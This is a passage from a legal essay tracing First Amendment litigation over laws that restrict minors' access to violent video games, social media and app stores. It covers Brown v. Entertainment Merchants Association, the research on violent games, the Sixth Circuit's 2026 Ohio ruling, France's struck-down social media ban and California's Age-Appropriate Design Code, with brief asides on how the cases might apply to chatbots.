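Posner also argued that children need access to ideas that adults dislike, because they can vote at eighteen and cannot form political views overnight if the state has decided until then what they may hear. He cited the young German soldiers who had come through the Hitler Youth as a warning. The city answered that a child could still play if a parent came along. Posner replied that many parents were too busy to go, and that most teenagers would not play if they had to bring their mothers.

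Posner thought a narrower city ordinance might survive if it covered games that simulated death convincingly or had no story. In *The House of the Dead*, the most violent game before the court, the player instead shoots cartoonish zombies to protect himself and others.

### Whether games are speech

In St. Louis County, the trial judge held that video games were not speech. He reviewed four of them and found "no conveyance of ideas," according to the passage quoted in *Federal judge says videogames not speech, can be regulated* (McCullagh, 2002). He thought video games had more in common with board games and sports than with films.

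In *Interactive Digital Software Association v. St. Louis County* (2003), the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Missouri and Minnesota, overturned the decision. Judge Morris Sheppard Arnold reasoned that if the First Amendment protects Jackson Pollock's paintings and Lewis Carroll's nonsense verse, it also protects the pictures, music and stories in a game. He added that the county wanted to restrict the games because their content supposedly affected what players thought and did, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the games express nothing. A state that restricts a chatbot for fear of what its replies will persuade a teenager to believe will have the same difficulty arguing that those replies express nothing.

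The county's evidence was weak. A psychologist said that violent games lead to aggressive behavior "in the immediate situation." The few studies were inconclusive or used adult subjects. A high school principal testified but admitted knowing nothing about any link between games and psychological harm. Arnold required empirical support for the claim that the games harm minors. He also rejected the argument that the county was only helping parents. Governments may support parents, he wrote, but they may not use parental authority as a pretext for silencing protected speech.

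### What the experiments measured

Illinois made it a crime in 2005 to sell or rent minors a game with "human-on-human violence." Judge Matthew Kennelly (2005) held a two-day hearing on the science in *Entertainment Software Ass'n v. Blagojevich*, and Anderson testified for the state.

In several of Anderson's experiments, college students played a violent or a nonviolent game and then entered a contest in which the winner could punish the loser with a blast of noise. The opponents did not exist. Anderson treated a longer or more intense blast as a sign of aggression. In one experiment, the two groups' blasts differed in length by milliseconds. In another, the highest average intensity among players of the violent game was 5.93 on a ten-point scale, and the lowest among the others was 3.98. Anderson also surveyed students about their behavior, but fewer than a tenth reported any aggression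 once he left out trivial acts such as throwing snowballs.

Only one study had followed children over time. Anderson's colleague Douglas Gentile asked third-, fourth- and fifth-graders about their games and collected reports on their behavior from parents and teachers. Heavier play of violent games predicted which children would later get into fights, and the link held once Gentile took their earlier fights into account. But exposure to game violence accounted for at most 4 percent of the increase in aggression.

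Kennelly found that the researchers had not ruled out the most obvious alternative explanation, that aggressive children like violent games. They also had not shown that the effect lasted or that it was greater than the effect of television or poverty. Another witness for the state presented brain scans that supposedly showed reduced activity in the region that controls behavior. He conceded that the scans did not establish causation, and the industry's expert pointed out that lower activity can also mean a person has become good at a task. The legislature had weakened its case by collecting 17 articles that linked media violence to aggression, 14 of them by Anderson and his coauthors, and none that disagreed.

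Preventing violence was one of the state's aims, and Kennelly held that a state can restrict speech for that reason only if it shows that the speech is directed at producing imminent lawless action and likely to produce it. A slow effect on a child's character could not meet that standard. Posner and Arnold had required only solid proof of harm, as the Supreme Court later did.

The Illinois law was also underinclusive, meaning that it left other sources of the same harm unrestricted. Courts treat this as a sign that a legislature may have had some other motive. In a 2004 Federal Trade Commission test, unaccompanied teenagers bought games rated M, for ages 17 and over, 69 percent of the time, R-rated films 81 percent of the time and music with explicit lyrics 83 percent of the time. Illinois had restricted neither the films nor the music.

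Finally, Kennelly found the statute vague because it depended on the word "human." Game characters include zombies, mutants and gods, and some change species during the game or come back from the dead. A shopkeeper facing a fine could not be sure which characters counted as human.

### The "18" sticker

Illinois appealed only the ruling on its companion ban on sexually explicit games, not the one on violent games. The companion ban should have been easier to defend, as the industry did not challenge restrictions on sexual games in St. Louis County and Michigan. But Illinois had left out the usual exception for works with serious value for minors. In *Entertainment Software Association v. Rod R. Blagojevich*, Judge Ann Williams (2006) pointed to *God of War*, a game on Homeric themes that contains one scene with two bare-breasted women. A shop could have faced prosecution for selling it to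 a 17-year-old.

The law also required a two-inch-square sticker reading "18" on every sexually explicit game. Governments may make sellers disclose plain facts, such as that a product contains mercury. But Williams held that the sticker conveyed an opinion about whether a game was sexually explicit, which the maker or seller might not share. She therefore applied strict scrutiny, which the sticker failed because Illinois could have run its own campaign to tell parents about the industry's ratings. Parents were already involved in 83 percent of game purchases for minors.

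Shops also had to display large signs about those ratings and hand out brochures. Williams struck down both requirements because they made retailers promote the judgments of a private ratings board. She also objected to the size of the notices, comparing the sticker to a health warning about shellfish that took up half a menu. The trial court ordered Illinois to pay the Entertainment Software Association more than $500,000, according to JURIST's *Video game industry wins two more court victories against violence laws* (2006).

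### Michigan and Minnesota

Michigan passed a law barring the sale of "ultra-violent explicit" games to anyone under 17. According to the Michigan Senate Fiscal Agency, a federal judge blocked the law before it could take effect in December 2005 and struck it down permanently the following March.

Minnesota used the industry's own ratings instead of writing a definition. Cohen (2006) reported in *Constitutionality of Proposals to Prohibit the Sale or Rental to Minors* that members of Congress had received similar proposals. Minnesota's law was also unusual in fining the customer. According to the Media Coalition, anyone under 17 who bought or rented a game rated M or AO (adults only) would have owed the state $25.

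The Eighth Circuit also struck down this law, in 2008, with some reluctance. Courthouse News reported that the judges believed violent games affect children psychologically and mentioned their own "(dare we say commonsense) feelings" on the subject. But the St. Louis County decision required them to demand proof of a causal link, which Minnesota did not have.

### No new category for children

In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a 2005 California law that banned the sale or rental of "violent video games" to anyone under 18. The law covered games in which a player could kill, maim, dismember or sexually assault the image of a human being. The game as a whole also had to appeal to "a deviant or morbid interest of minors," offend community standards of what is suitable for minors, and lack serious value for them. Covered games had to carry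 an "18" label, and violators risked a fine of up to $1,000. Parents, grandparents, aunts, uncles and guardians could still give minors the games.

The Court struck down the law by 7 votes to 2, with Justice Scalia writing for five justices. California had conceded that games are speech, so the main legal question was whether violent games were an unprotected kind of speech.

California's drafters had copied the legal test for obscenity, replacing sex with violence. Scalia replied that obscenity covers only sexual conduct, and that a legislature can't extend it to violence by borrowing the test's wording. A year earlier, in *United States v. Stevens* (2010), the Court had struck down a federal ban on depictions of animal cruelty because the country had no tradition of restricting them. Scalia found no tradition of keeping violent stories from children either. His examples of such stories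 included "Hansel and Gretel," in which the children bake their captor in an oven.

*Ginsberg* did not support California's law either. New York had taken a category of speech that was already unprotected for adults and adjusted its boundary for younger readers. California, which did not claim that it could ban violent games for adults, wanted to create a category of speech unprotected only for children. Scalia called this "unprecedented and mistaken."

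He acknowledged that adults had often blamed violent entertainment for delinquency, first dime novels, then films, radio dramas and comic books. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham told a Senate committee that even Superman comics harmed children's ethical development. New York's legislature passed a ban on selling certain comics to minors, but Governor Thomas Dewey vetoed it as unconstitutional.

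### Bugs Bunny and the burden of proof

California admitted that it could not show a direct causal link between violent games and harm. It asked the Court to defer to the legislature's prediction, based on competing studies, that such a link existed. Scalia answered that courts give that kind of deference under intermediate scrutiny, but that under strict scrutiny the state has to identify an actual problem and loses if the evidence is ambiguous.

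He thought the evidence was worse than ambiguous. Most of the studies showed only correlation, and the effects they found were tiny. For example, children who had just played a violent game were more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore." Anderson had testified in another case that the effects of violent games were about the same size as those of television violence. He also admitted finding the same effects when children watched Bugs Bunny cartoons, played *Sonic the Hedgehog* or looked at a picture of a gun.

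Scalia wrote that every court to consider these studies had rejected them. This was a slight exaggeration, since the Indianapolis trial judge had accepted two of them under a looser test, but no ruling that accepted them had survived an appeal.

The law was also underinclusive because it did not restrict violent cartoons, books or films, and Scalia thought this enough by itself to defeat it. The exception for relatives made this problem worse. If the games were as dangerous as California claimed, it was odd to let a child have one with an uncle's approval, especially when nobody had to verify the relationship.

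California also defended the law as a help to parents. The industry's ratings counted heavily against the law, much as filters had counted against the internet laws. The FTC reported in 2009 that about 20 percent of minors under 17 who tried to buy M-rated games succeeded, down from 69 percent in 2004. Scalia noted that about 18 percent of retailers illegally sold alcohol to underage customers, and he did not think closing the rest of such a gap was a compelling interest.

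The law was also overinclusive as a help to parents, because it restricted children whose parents did not mind the games. Scalia doubted that a state may require a parent's permission before a child receives protected speech. A state could perhaps make concert promoters turn away children whose parents had asked them to. But if a state could require consent in advance, it could also make it a crime to admit a 17-year-old to a political rally or a church without a parent's permission. The appeals court that ruled for Ohio's social media law in 2026 had to distinguish *Brown* on this point.

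### What "interactive" meant

The argument from interactivity made a legal claim, that playing a game is conduct more than speech, and a factual claim, that acting out a killing affects a child more than reading about one. The judges firmly rejected the legal claim, holding that interaction does not take a game outside the First Amendment. They rejected the factual claim because nobody had proved it.

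Posner called the distinction between games and books superficial. All literature is interactive, he wrote, and "the better it is, the more interactive," because readers identify with characters and quarrel with them. Readers' protests led Dickens to give *Great Expectations* a happier ending. A film audience, he argued, feels its own finger on the trigger when Dirty Harry shoots a villain. He accepted that pressing a button might produce a deeper "surge of aggressive joy," but he had seen no evidence of it.

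The claim that all literature is interactive is clever but uses the word loosely. A reader who grieves for a character has no effect on what happens to him, and when Dickens changed an ending, he changed it for every reader. Arnold and Scalia made a closer comparison, to books that let readers choose the plot by turning to one page or another. Scalia dated these to *The Adventures of You: Sugarcane Island* (1969). He saw players' participation in the violence as a difference of degree.

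Justice Alito, joined by Chief Justice Roberts, agreed that California's law was invalid but objected to this reasoning. He pointed out that a printed book can offer only a few paths through a story, while a game may offer an enormous number. The game developers' association, which supported the industry, described games as "far more concretely interactive" than books. Alito asked readers to compare the murder of the pawnbroker in *Crime and Punishment* with a game in which the player decides to kill her, swings the ax with his own arms and hears her cry out.

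Alito wanted the Court to be cautious with new technology and not assume it is essentially the same as something familiar. He reasoned that its effects may appear only with time, and that legislators may understand them better than judges do. He would have struck down the law only for vagueness. Americans have fairly settled views about which sexual pictures are unfit for children, he argued, but not about which violence is "deviant" or "morbid." California had also not distinguished between small children and 17-year-olds.

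Scalia answered that games differ from books, but not in a way that stops them from being speech. The studies concerned video games themselves and had failed to prove the harm. If Alito was unsure whether games were different, California had not met its burden.

Alito seems right that video games may affect people differently than books do, and Scalia seems right that California had to prove the harm. *Brown* leaves open the possibility that an interactive product could be more harmful than a book. A legislature with good evidence about a particular product could still try to satisfy strict scrutiny, though whether such evidence exists for chatbots is a separate question. The comparison with choose-your-own-adventure books would also be weaker for a chatbot, since every ending in *Sugarcane Island* was written in advance.

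### The dissents

Justice Thomas would have upheld the law on historical grounds. He argued that the people who ratified the First Amendment gave parents almost complete authority over their children, including what they read, and would not have understood "the freedom of speech" to include a right to speak to children without going through their parents. He noted that current law still supports parental authority, for instance by requiring a parent's consent before a 17-year-old enlists. Scalia replied that no case supported Thomas's view. Thomas thought the lack of precedent irrelevant because he was asking what the words meant when Americans adopted them.

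Justice Breyer applied strict scrutiny but thought California's law satisfied it. He considered the burden on speech modest because adults could still buy the games and children could still play them with a parent's help. He cited longitudinal studies, which follow the same people over time, and experiments that found more aggression in children who played a violent game than in children who watched one. He added that the armed forces train soldiers with video games because people learn by practice and reward. He also relied on the conclusion of several professional bodies, including the American Psychological Association, that violent games increase aggression.

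Breyer admitted that he lacked the expertise to say which researchers were right, and he listed studies on both sides in two appendices. He thought courts should defer to the legislature when the evidence was disputed, while Scalia treated the dispute as a reason to strike down the law. Breyer also doubted that the ratings were an adequate alternative. Minors could still buy M-rated games nearly half the time at one large chain, and shops might enforce the ratings less strictly once the threat of regulation had gone.

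Justice Breyer's best argument in dissent was that the ruling made the law inconsistent. A state may stop a 13-year-old boy from buying a magazine with a picture of a naked woman. After *Brown*, it may not stop him from buying a game in which he binds, tortures and kills a woman, unless she is also topless. The majority's only real answer was that American law has long treated sex and violence differently, which explains the result but does not show that it protects children sensibly.

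Only four justices joined Scalia's opinion. When the Court decided *Paxton* in 2025, Kagan and Sotomayor were the only members of that five-justice majority still serving. Roberts, Alito and Thomas, who had not joined the opinion, also remained.

### Research since *Brown*

Later research has mostly supported the Court's view that the effects are small. *Metaanalysis of the relationship between violent video game play and physical aggression over time* (Prescott, Sargent and Hull, 2018) combined 24 studies that followed more than 17,000 young people. Those who played violent games more became slightly more aggressive over time, even after accounting for their initial aggression. The standardized effect was about 0.11, where 0 means no association, or 0.08 after adjustment for other influences.

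Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson (2020) reached a lower figure in *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play and youth aggressive behaviour?* Across 28 samples with about 21,000 young people, the correlation was 0.06, which accounts for less than half of one percent of the differences in aggression. In the studies that best followed good research practice, it was about 0.01, too small to distinguish from zero. Przybylski and Weinstein (2019), who published their plan of analysis in advance, found no association among 1,004 British 14- and 15-year-olds.

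Scalia's complaint that the research showed only correlation is now somewhat dated, because many of these studies account for children's earlier behavior, though they still cannot exclude every other cause. In 2015 the American Psychological Association replaced the resolution that Breyer had quoted, and in 2020 it revised the new one. In the 2020 version, it found a small but reliable association between violent games and aggressive acts such as yelling and pushing, but insufficient evidence of a causal link to violent behavior.

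## Age checks and parental consent for social media and app stores

After *Brown*, legislatures that wanted to protect children online had good reason to avoid singling out particular kinds of speech. Starting in 2023, many states regulated accounts instead. These laws typically bar social media companies from giving accounts to anyone under 16 or 18 without a parent's consent, and they often require companies to check every user's age. Federal trial judges blocked most of these laws between 2023 and 2025. Appeals courts have since let several take effect, but have rarely ruled that they are constitutional.

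### Why trial judges blocked most of the laws

Arkansas was the first state to lose in court. Its 2023 law required large platforms to verify the age of new account holders and get a parent's consent for those under 18. A federal judge blocked the law the day before it was due to take effect and struck it down in March 2025. Judges also blocked laws in Ohio, Georgia and Louisiana. In June 2025 the Georgia judge counted at least eight other state laws that NetChoice had challenged, nearly all of which courts had blocked. Judge Eric Clay quoted that count in *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* (2026), the Sixth Circuit appeal over Ohio's law.

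The laws restricted access to places where most of the speech is lawful for children. Arkansas argued that it already kept minors out of bars and casinos. The judge replied that minors have no constitutional right to drink and that a bar exists to serve alcohol, whereas people use social media mainly to speak and read what others say. Ohio's trial judge, Algenon Marbley, compared social media to a library. In his view, a state worried about the adults-only section may not shut children out of the whole building until a parent gives permission.

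Most of the laws also depended on content, which led judges to apply strict scrutiny. Ohio's law covers sites that target children or that a company can reasonably expect children to use, and it lists eleven factors for identifying them, including subject matter, music and the presence of celebrities who appeal to children. It exempts sites where users only review products or comment on stories from an "established and widely recognized" news outlet. An official therefore has to look at what a site publishes to know whether the law applies.

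The states had better evidence than California in *Brown*, but it was still mixed. Ohio relied on a 2023 advisory from the U.S. Surgeon General. The advisory cites a study of 6,595 adolescents aged 12 to 15, in which those who spent more than three hours a day on social media had twice the risk of poor mental health, even after adjustment for their earlier mental health. It also cites a natural experiment based on Facebook's staggered rollout to American colleges, which was associated with a 9 percent rise in depression and a 12 percent rise in anxiety among students. But college students are older than the children Ohio wanted to protect, and the advisory acknowledged that most of the research showed only correlation. Marbley found this evidence too weak to satisfy strict scrutiny.

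NetChoice also pointed out that phones, home networks and many platforms already have controls that let parents limit apps, content and time. A state could tell parents about these tools, much as Congress could have promoted filters and Illinois could have publicized the video game ratings.

### What a temporary order decides

A state that loses at the preliminary injunction stage can appeal, but the appeal may take a year or more. In the meantime, it can ask the appeals court for a stay, which suspends the injunction and lets the state enforce its law. Judges consider which side is likely to win and which would suffer more from waiting. The side that loses the stay request can then go to the Supreme Court, which often issues emergency orders without giving reasons. The Court said in 2025 that these orders do not settle the merits, but that lower courts should take account of them in similar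 cases. A law can therefore operate for years before any court decides whether it is valid.

Mississippi's law requires platforms to make reasonable efforts to verify ages and to get a parent's consent for every user under 18. A trial judge blocked it twice. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, stayed the second injunction in July 2025 without explanation, and the Supreme Court refused to lift the stay on August 14. That was a win for the state, but Justice Kavanaugh, the only justice who explained his vote, thought the law would probably violate the First Amendment under the Court's precedents. He voted to leave it in force because NetChoice had not shown that the harm from waiting weighed in its favor.

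Florida bars children under 14 from covered platforms and requires a parent's consent at 14 and 15. It defines covered platforms by heavy use among children and by features such as endless scrolling and autoplay video, not by subject matter. A trial judge blocked the law in June 2025. In November the Eleventh Circuit, which also hears appeals from Georgia, stayed his order 2 to 1. The majority applied intermediate scrutiny. Judge Robin Rosenbaum wrote in dissent that the law effectively stops many minors from speaking online at all. The majority only predicted who would win, but its prediction suggests that a state may face an easier test if it defines coverage by a platform's design.

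Texas went further than any of these states and regulated the app stores. Its law requires the stores to verify the age of account holders and to get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app or makes a purchase inside one. In December 2025 a federal judge blocked the law just before it was due to take effect. He compared it to a rule that every bookshop must check ages at the door, admit minors only with a parent's consent, and ask the parent again before selling them a book.

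On July 6, 2026, the Supreme Court let Texas enforce its age verification law for app downloads for now (Scripps News, *Supreme Court lets Texas enforce app download age verification law*, 2026). The law covers most apps regardless of what they do, so a Texas teenager now needs a parent's permission to download a chatbot app, as she would for a Bible app or a chess game. The law does not cover a chatbot she opens in a web browser.

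### Ohio's law before the Sixth Circuit

The Ohio appeal was different because Marbley had already entered a final judgment for NetChoice and permanently blocked the law. On June 18, 2026, a Sixth Circuit panel reversed him 2–1 and ordered judgment for the state.

Ohio's law protects children under 16. It covers services where users can interact with one another, build profiles, list their contacts and post material for others to see, so it would not cover a chatbot that only talks with its user. A covered company must get a parent's consent before a child agrees to any contract, including the terms of service, and must refuse access without it. It must also give the parent a list of the site's moderation features. Fines are up to $1,000 a day at first and up to $10,000 a day after 90 days. The law does not require age checks. Ohio's lawyer told the trial court that a company does not have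 to investigate a child who lies about being 16.

Clay, who wrote the lead opinion, accepted that platforms engage in protected speech when they choose which posts to show, and that a consent rule would shrink their audience. He found the law content-based because of the eleven factors and the exemption for news, so he applied strict scrutiny. He upheld the law, which is rare under that test.

Clay had to explain why *Brown* did not control the case. California had barred minors from buying games with particular content, whereas Ohio does not limit what a child may see once a parent has agreed. Clay thought the law was aimed at the effects of using social media, such as lost sleep, compulsive use and contact with predators. That view is hard to reconcile with his finding, two pages earlier, that the law favors news over other subjects.

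Clay also thought Ohio's evidence was stronger than California's. The Surgeon General and other researchers had linked social media to depression and distorted body image, which are more serious than the brief aggressive feelings in the video game studies. In *Brown* the state's expert had found similar effects from cartoons, but NetChoice had not shown that other media harm children as social media does. Clay held that Ohio had enough evidence because the link was "neither novel nor implausible." That standard comes from an earlier election-law case and is lower than the one in *Brown*, where ambiguous proof counted against the state. He also expected NetChoice to compare social media with other media, although strict scrutiny puts the burden on the government.

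Clay's most original argument answered Justice Scalia's objection in *Brown* that consent rules impose the state's view of what parents ought to want. Clay said Ohio takes no position on whether parents should consent. In his account, the danger comes from children signing contracts and using the platforms without supervision, so a parent's involvement reduces the harm whatever the parent decides. He therefore called the consent requirement a "marginal burden" that fits the problem closely. He added that a state could not use such a requirement to control information about American history or medical services.

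Clay rejected parental controls as an alternative because parents cannot supervise a child on a platform they have never heard of. Under a consent rule, they learn about the platform before the child joins. This is his best point, since publicizing existing parental controls would not do that. But he cited no figures on how many parents are unaware of their children's accounts, and the Court required that kind of proof in *Playboy*.

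Judge Kevin Ritz dissented. He agreed with Clay that strict scrutiny applied but thought the law failed it. A parent has to consent only once, after which the child may use the platform all night without further oversight. Ritz could not see how this would prevent depression or addiction unless parents refused consent. If the platforms are as dangerous as Ohio says, one signature is weak protection. Scalia had made the same criticism of letting an uncle approve a violent game. Ritz also doubted that a company could tell whether the adult who signs a form or telephones is the child's parent. If unfair contracts were the problem, Ohio could have banned the unfair terms.

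Ritz has the better reading of *Brown*. Clay's distinctions are real, but they depend on treating parental permission as a small burden. For a 15-year-old whose parent refuses or cannot be reached, it is a complete bar. Mike Masnick (2026) of Techdirt accused the lead opinion of opening with nothing but "cherry-picked" horror stories. His criticism goes too far, because Clay acknowledged that much of the evidence shows only correlation and that social media benefits some children.

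Judge Alice Batchelder voted for Ohio without deciding whether the law satisfies the First Amendment. She relied on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court set the evidence rule for facial challenges. Ohio's law covers private messages as well as curated feeds, and a company may have a weaker speech claim when it only carries messages. After *Moody*, Marbley had asked whether the parties wanted to add evidence, and NetChoice had said the record was sufficient. Batchelder held NetChoice to that answer. She also doubted that strict scrutiny was the right test.

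| Question | Clay | Batchelder | Ritz |
|---|---|---|---|
| May NetChoice argue for child users? | No | No | Yes |
| Does the law burden some protected speech? | Yes | Almost certainly | Yes |
| Does strict scrutiny apply? | Yes | Doubtful, left open | Yes |
| Does the law satisfy the First Amendment? | NetChoice has not shown otherwise | Left open | No |
| Is the law too vague to enforce? | No | No | Left open |
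| Who should win? | Ohio | Ohio | NetChoice |

Clay was therefore alone in his reasons for distinguishing *Brown* and in describing consent as a marginal burden. The two judges who ruled for Ohio agreed that NetChoice could not assert children's rights and that it had not proved its case against the whole law. They also agreed that the law was not too vague. Clay thought it might be unclear for some companies but not for all, while Batchelder found the basic standard clear. Two judges favored strict scrutiny, but one was Ritz, who dissented, and courts generally do not count a dissenter's reasons when deciding what a decision requires of later judges. Another state that cites *Yost* as proof that consent laws survive strict scrutiny is relying on one judge's opinion.

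### Who may argue for the children

People usually have to assert their own rights in court. Judges relax this rule in free speech cases because a law may deter others from speaking, and several courts had let NetChoice argue that consent laws violate the rights of young users. In *Yost*, Judges Clay and Batchelder refused because they thought the interests of NetChoice's member companies conflicted with the children's. Clay cited an estimate that six platforms earn $11 billion a year from advertising aimed at American users under 18. He suspected that NetChoice would argue for the broadest possible right of access even if it harmed minors. Batchelder described the law as consumer protection, an area where sellers and customers are often on opposite sides.

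Ritz replied that the only question was whether the companies would argue effectively for the right of access, and that their profits gave them every reason to do so. In a 1976 case, the Supreme Court had let a seller of alcohol assert young men's right to buy it, even though the seller profited from the sales and there was evidence that drinking harmed young men. He also thought teenagers were unlikely to sue for themselves, since a lawsuit is expensive and might reveal the identity of someone who wants to speak anonymously.

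This dispute affected how much evidence a court needed, as well as who could bring a claim. Every covered platform must turn away a child who lacks parental consent, so the children's claim is much the same on every site. Ritz therefore thought a court could judge the whole law at once. The companies' claim varies with how each service handles speech, which is why Batchelder wanted so much evidence.

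Batchelder answered Ritz's concern about teenagers by pointing out that some in Texas had already sued over a similar law. Five weeks later, in *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton* (2026), the Fifth Circuit ruled that those plaintiffs could not challenge most of the provisions they objected to. The case concerns a 2023 Texas law, separate from the one on app stores, that among other things requires platforms to keep known minors from material that "promotes, glorifies, or facilitates" suicide, eating disorders, drug abuse or bullying.

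The plaintiffs included a student group, a 16-year-old who used social media for debate research, and Brandon Closson, an adult who posts about living with bipolar disorder. Closson feared that platforms would hide his posts from teenagers, including a humorous video of a gorilla drinking beer that warned against a last binge before sobriety. Judge Dana Douglas wrote that he had not shown this was likely, because the law regulates platforms rather than their users and his posts plainly offered help. A YouTube executive had declared that the company "may" have to hide every mention of self-harm from minors, but Douglas thought this was weak evidence of what it would do.

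An Ohio teenager would probably find it easier to show an injury than a Texas teenager, because Ohio's law expressly tells companies to refuse her an account without parental consent, while Texas's filtering rule leaves platforms to decide which posts to hide. Douglas noted that the Texas plaintiffs might still be able to supply the missing evidence. Even so, teenagers who sue over a filtering rule may have to wait until a platform has hidden something from them.

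The companies won their own challenge to the Texas filtering rule under Section 230, a 1996 federal law that forbids treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Douglas held that Section 230 overrides the Texas rule because a duty to filter posts is a duty to monitor and remove other people's speech. Judge James Ho dissented on this point, arguing that a platform speaks for itself when it chooses which posts to show, so Texas was regulating the platform's own conduct. Because Section 230 was enough to decide the issue, the majority did not rule on the First Amendment question.

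A chatbot company may not be able to use the same defense, because its model writes the replies. If a state orders chatbots to avoid the subjects on Texas's list, the company could have to argue the free speech question the Fifth Circuit left open.

Two other parts of the Texas law remain in force. The trial judge refused to block the rule that users register their ages before they create accounts. He did block age checks for sites where more than a third of the material is sexual, but the Fifth Circuit lifted that block after the Supreme Court's decision in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* made it impossible to defend.

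### Since August 2026

Later rulings have not all favored the states. In late August 2026 a federal appeals court revived NetChoice's bid to block Tennessee's law, which requires a parent's consent for users under 18, according to MediaPost's *Tech Group Can Seek To Block Tennessee Social Media Law, Court Says* (2026). Tennessee's federal appeals go to the Sixth Circuit, so such challenges can still proceed there after *Yost*. The Eleventh Circuit's October ruling for Georgia rested mainly on the same gap in NetChoice's evidence that Batchelder had found in the Ohio case.

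The Supreme Court could settle much of this if it takes the Ohio case, but as of MediaPost's October 23 report, NetChoice had only previewed its petition in a court filing.

### France strikes down a ban without parental consent

France's parliament voted to ban children under 15 from social networks, starting on September 1, 2026, for new accounts and on January 1, 2027, for existing ones, according to the French government's *Observations gouvernement* (2026). Opposition deputies referred the law to the Constitutional Council, which struck down the ban on August 14, before it took effect, in *Décision n° 2026-911 DC* (2026).

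French judges ask whether a limit on free expression is necessary, suited to its aim and proportionate, rather than choosing among levels of scrutiny as American judges do. The Council accepted that lawmakers could restrict children's access to protect them from addiction, isolation, harassment, pornography and fraud. But the ban covered almost any platform where users connect and share material, regardless of its features, dangers or safeguards. It exempted online encyclopedias, educational and scientific collections and open-source projects, but not messaging applications, games with social functions or mutual-aid forums. The ban could therefore apply to services that nobody had shown to be dangerous. Judge Marbley had made much the same objection to Ohio's law.

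The Council also objected that the law gave parents no way to lift the ban or allow particular services, and that nobody had to consider a child's age, maturity or family situation. Parental consent would have loosened the French ban, but in the United States, under *Brown*, it looks like a restriction, because the child starts with a right of access and the state adds a condition. Florida's rule for children under 14 is also one that parents cannot waive, yet the Eleventh Circuit has let Florida enforce it while the case continues.

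The Council's remaining objection concerned privacy. A ban on children under 15 forces everyone, including adults, to prove their age, and the French law did not say how companies could ask for that proof or what limits applied. The Council did not rule out age checks, but it held that parliament had to write those safeguards into the law.

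## Rules on design, feeds, data and warning labels

Age limits and consent rules control who may open an account. Other laws regulate how a service works once children are using it, including how it ranks posts, how it handles their data and what warnings it shows. Legislators hoped judges would treat these rules as safety standards, like those for car seats, rather than as limits on speech. This has worked for some rules. Courts have mostly left in place the ones a company can follow without judging what any post says, and have mostly blocked those that require a company to repeat the state's opinion or predict which material will harm a child.

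### *Moody v. NetChoice*

The leading case on feeds, *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), concerned two state laws unrelated to children. Florida and Texas passed them in 2021 to stop the largest social media platforms from suppressing users' posts, mainly because legislators believed the platforms silenced conservatives. Justice Kagan wrote for the Supreme Court that a platform engages in expression when it removes, labels or demotes posts under its own standards. She relied on *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), in which the Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticized. A newspaper expresses itself by choosing which articles to print, even when outsiders write them, and a platform can do the same by choosing posts.

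In a footnote, Kagan left open the question of feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online" and ignore any independent standards for content. Justice Barrett, who joined the majority, also wondered whether a company is expressing anything if its algorithm just shows each user what that user will probably like.

The Court did not decide whether either law was valid. NetChoice had challenged both laws as a whole, but the lower courts had considered only the platforms' main feeds and ignored services such as private messaging. Kagan sent the cases back under the evidence rule that later defeated NetChoice in Georgia. Accounting for every way a law applies is an enormous job when the law covers much of the internet. In the Ninth Circuit's ruling in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, Nelson (2025) conceded that it may be unrealistic to expect this of a challenger. The Ninth Circuit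 is the federal appeals court for California and other western states.

### California's Age-Appropriate Design Code

California's legislature passed the Design Code unanimously in 2022. It applies to businesses whose online services children under 18 are likely to use. Its central provision required each business to assess in writing the risks its service posed to children, and then write a plan to reduce them. The law called this a "data protection" assessment, but a business also had to consider, where relevant, whether its design could expose children to harmful content and whether its algorithms or automatically playing videos could hurt them.

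California argued that the assessments concerned only how companies manage data. In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit disagreed, because the law defined data management by reference to the same questions the assessments asked. To answer them, a company had to give the state its opinion on whether lawful speech on its service was harmful, and then act on that opinion. The court contrasted this with a rule requiring businesses to report how many privacy requests they receive, which calls only for facts. It applied strict scrutiny and found that California could instead have encouraged voluntary filters or taught parents to use them. The facial challenge succeeded, only weeks after *Moody*, because the assessments raised the same problem for every business the law covered.

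The court sent most of the other provisions back to the trial judge, who blocked the entire law again in March 2025. She reasoned that nobody can tell whether children are likely to use a service without looking at its content. Smith (2026), in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, the second appeal in the case, rejected that reasoning. The law lists six signs that a service attracts children, and any one of them is enough. Some concern content, such as cartoons or celebrities who appeal to children, but two concern only the size of the young audience. California pointed out that minors can use Lyft, Ticketmaster and Venmo, which a court could identify from customer data alone. NetChoice had no evidence about how many businesses fell under each kind of sign, so it could not show that the definition was mostly unconstitutional. Ohio's list of eleven factors, by contrast, did not cover a service on audience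 numbers alone, and Judge Clay found it content-based in *NetChoice v. Yost*.

The appeals court also lifted the block on the Design Code's age-estimation rule, which requires a business to estimate users' ages or give everyone the privacy protections it gives children. A company that chooses the second option can publish whatever it likes to everyone without checking ages, so Smith doubted that the rule keeps anyone from reading anything. He left the trial judge to decide that point on a better record.

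Five other rules remained blocked because they were vague. One barred businesses from using a child's personal information in ways they had reason to know were "materially detrimental" to the child's health or well-being. Others restricted profiling and data collection unless a business had a compelling reason to think the practice served "the best interests of children." The last restricted "dark patterns," interfaces that manipulate users into choices they would not otherwise make.

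California gave easy examples of material harm, such as using a child's data to connect the child with an abuser. Smith thought the difficult cases were lost sleep, distraction and hurt feelings. The law referred to harm to "a child," so a company with millions of young users might owe a penalty because one of them reacted badly. "Best interests" has a settled meaning in custody disputes, where a judge studies one child's circumstances, but a website would have to decide in advance what was best for all children.

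The appeals court blocked the data rules only for their wording, and the trial judge had thought that the free speech challenge to them would probably fail. A legislature could avoid the problem by naming the prohibited uses of data.

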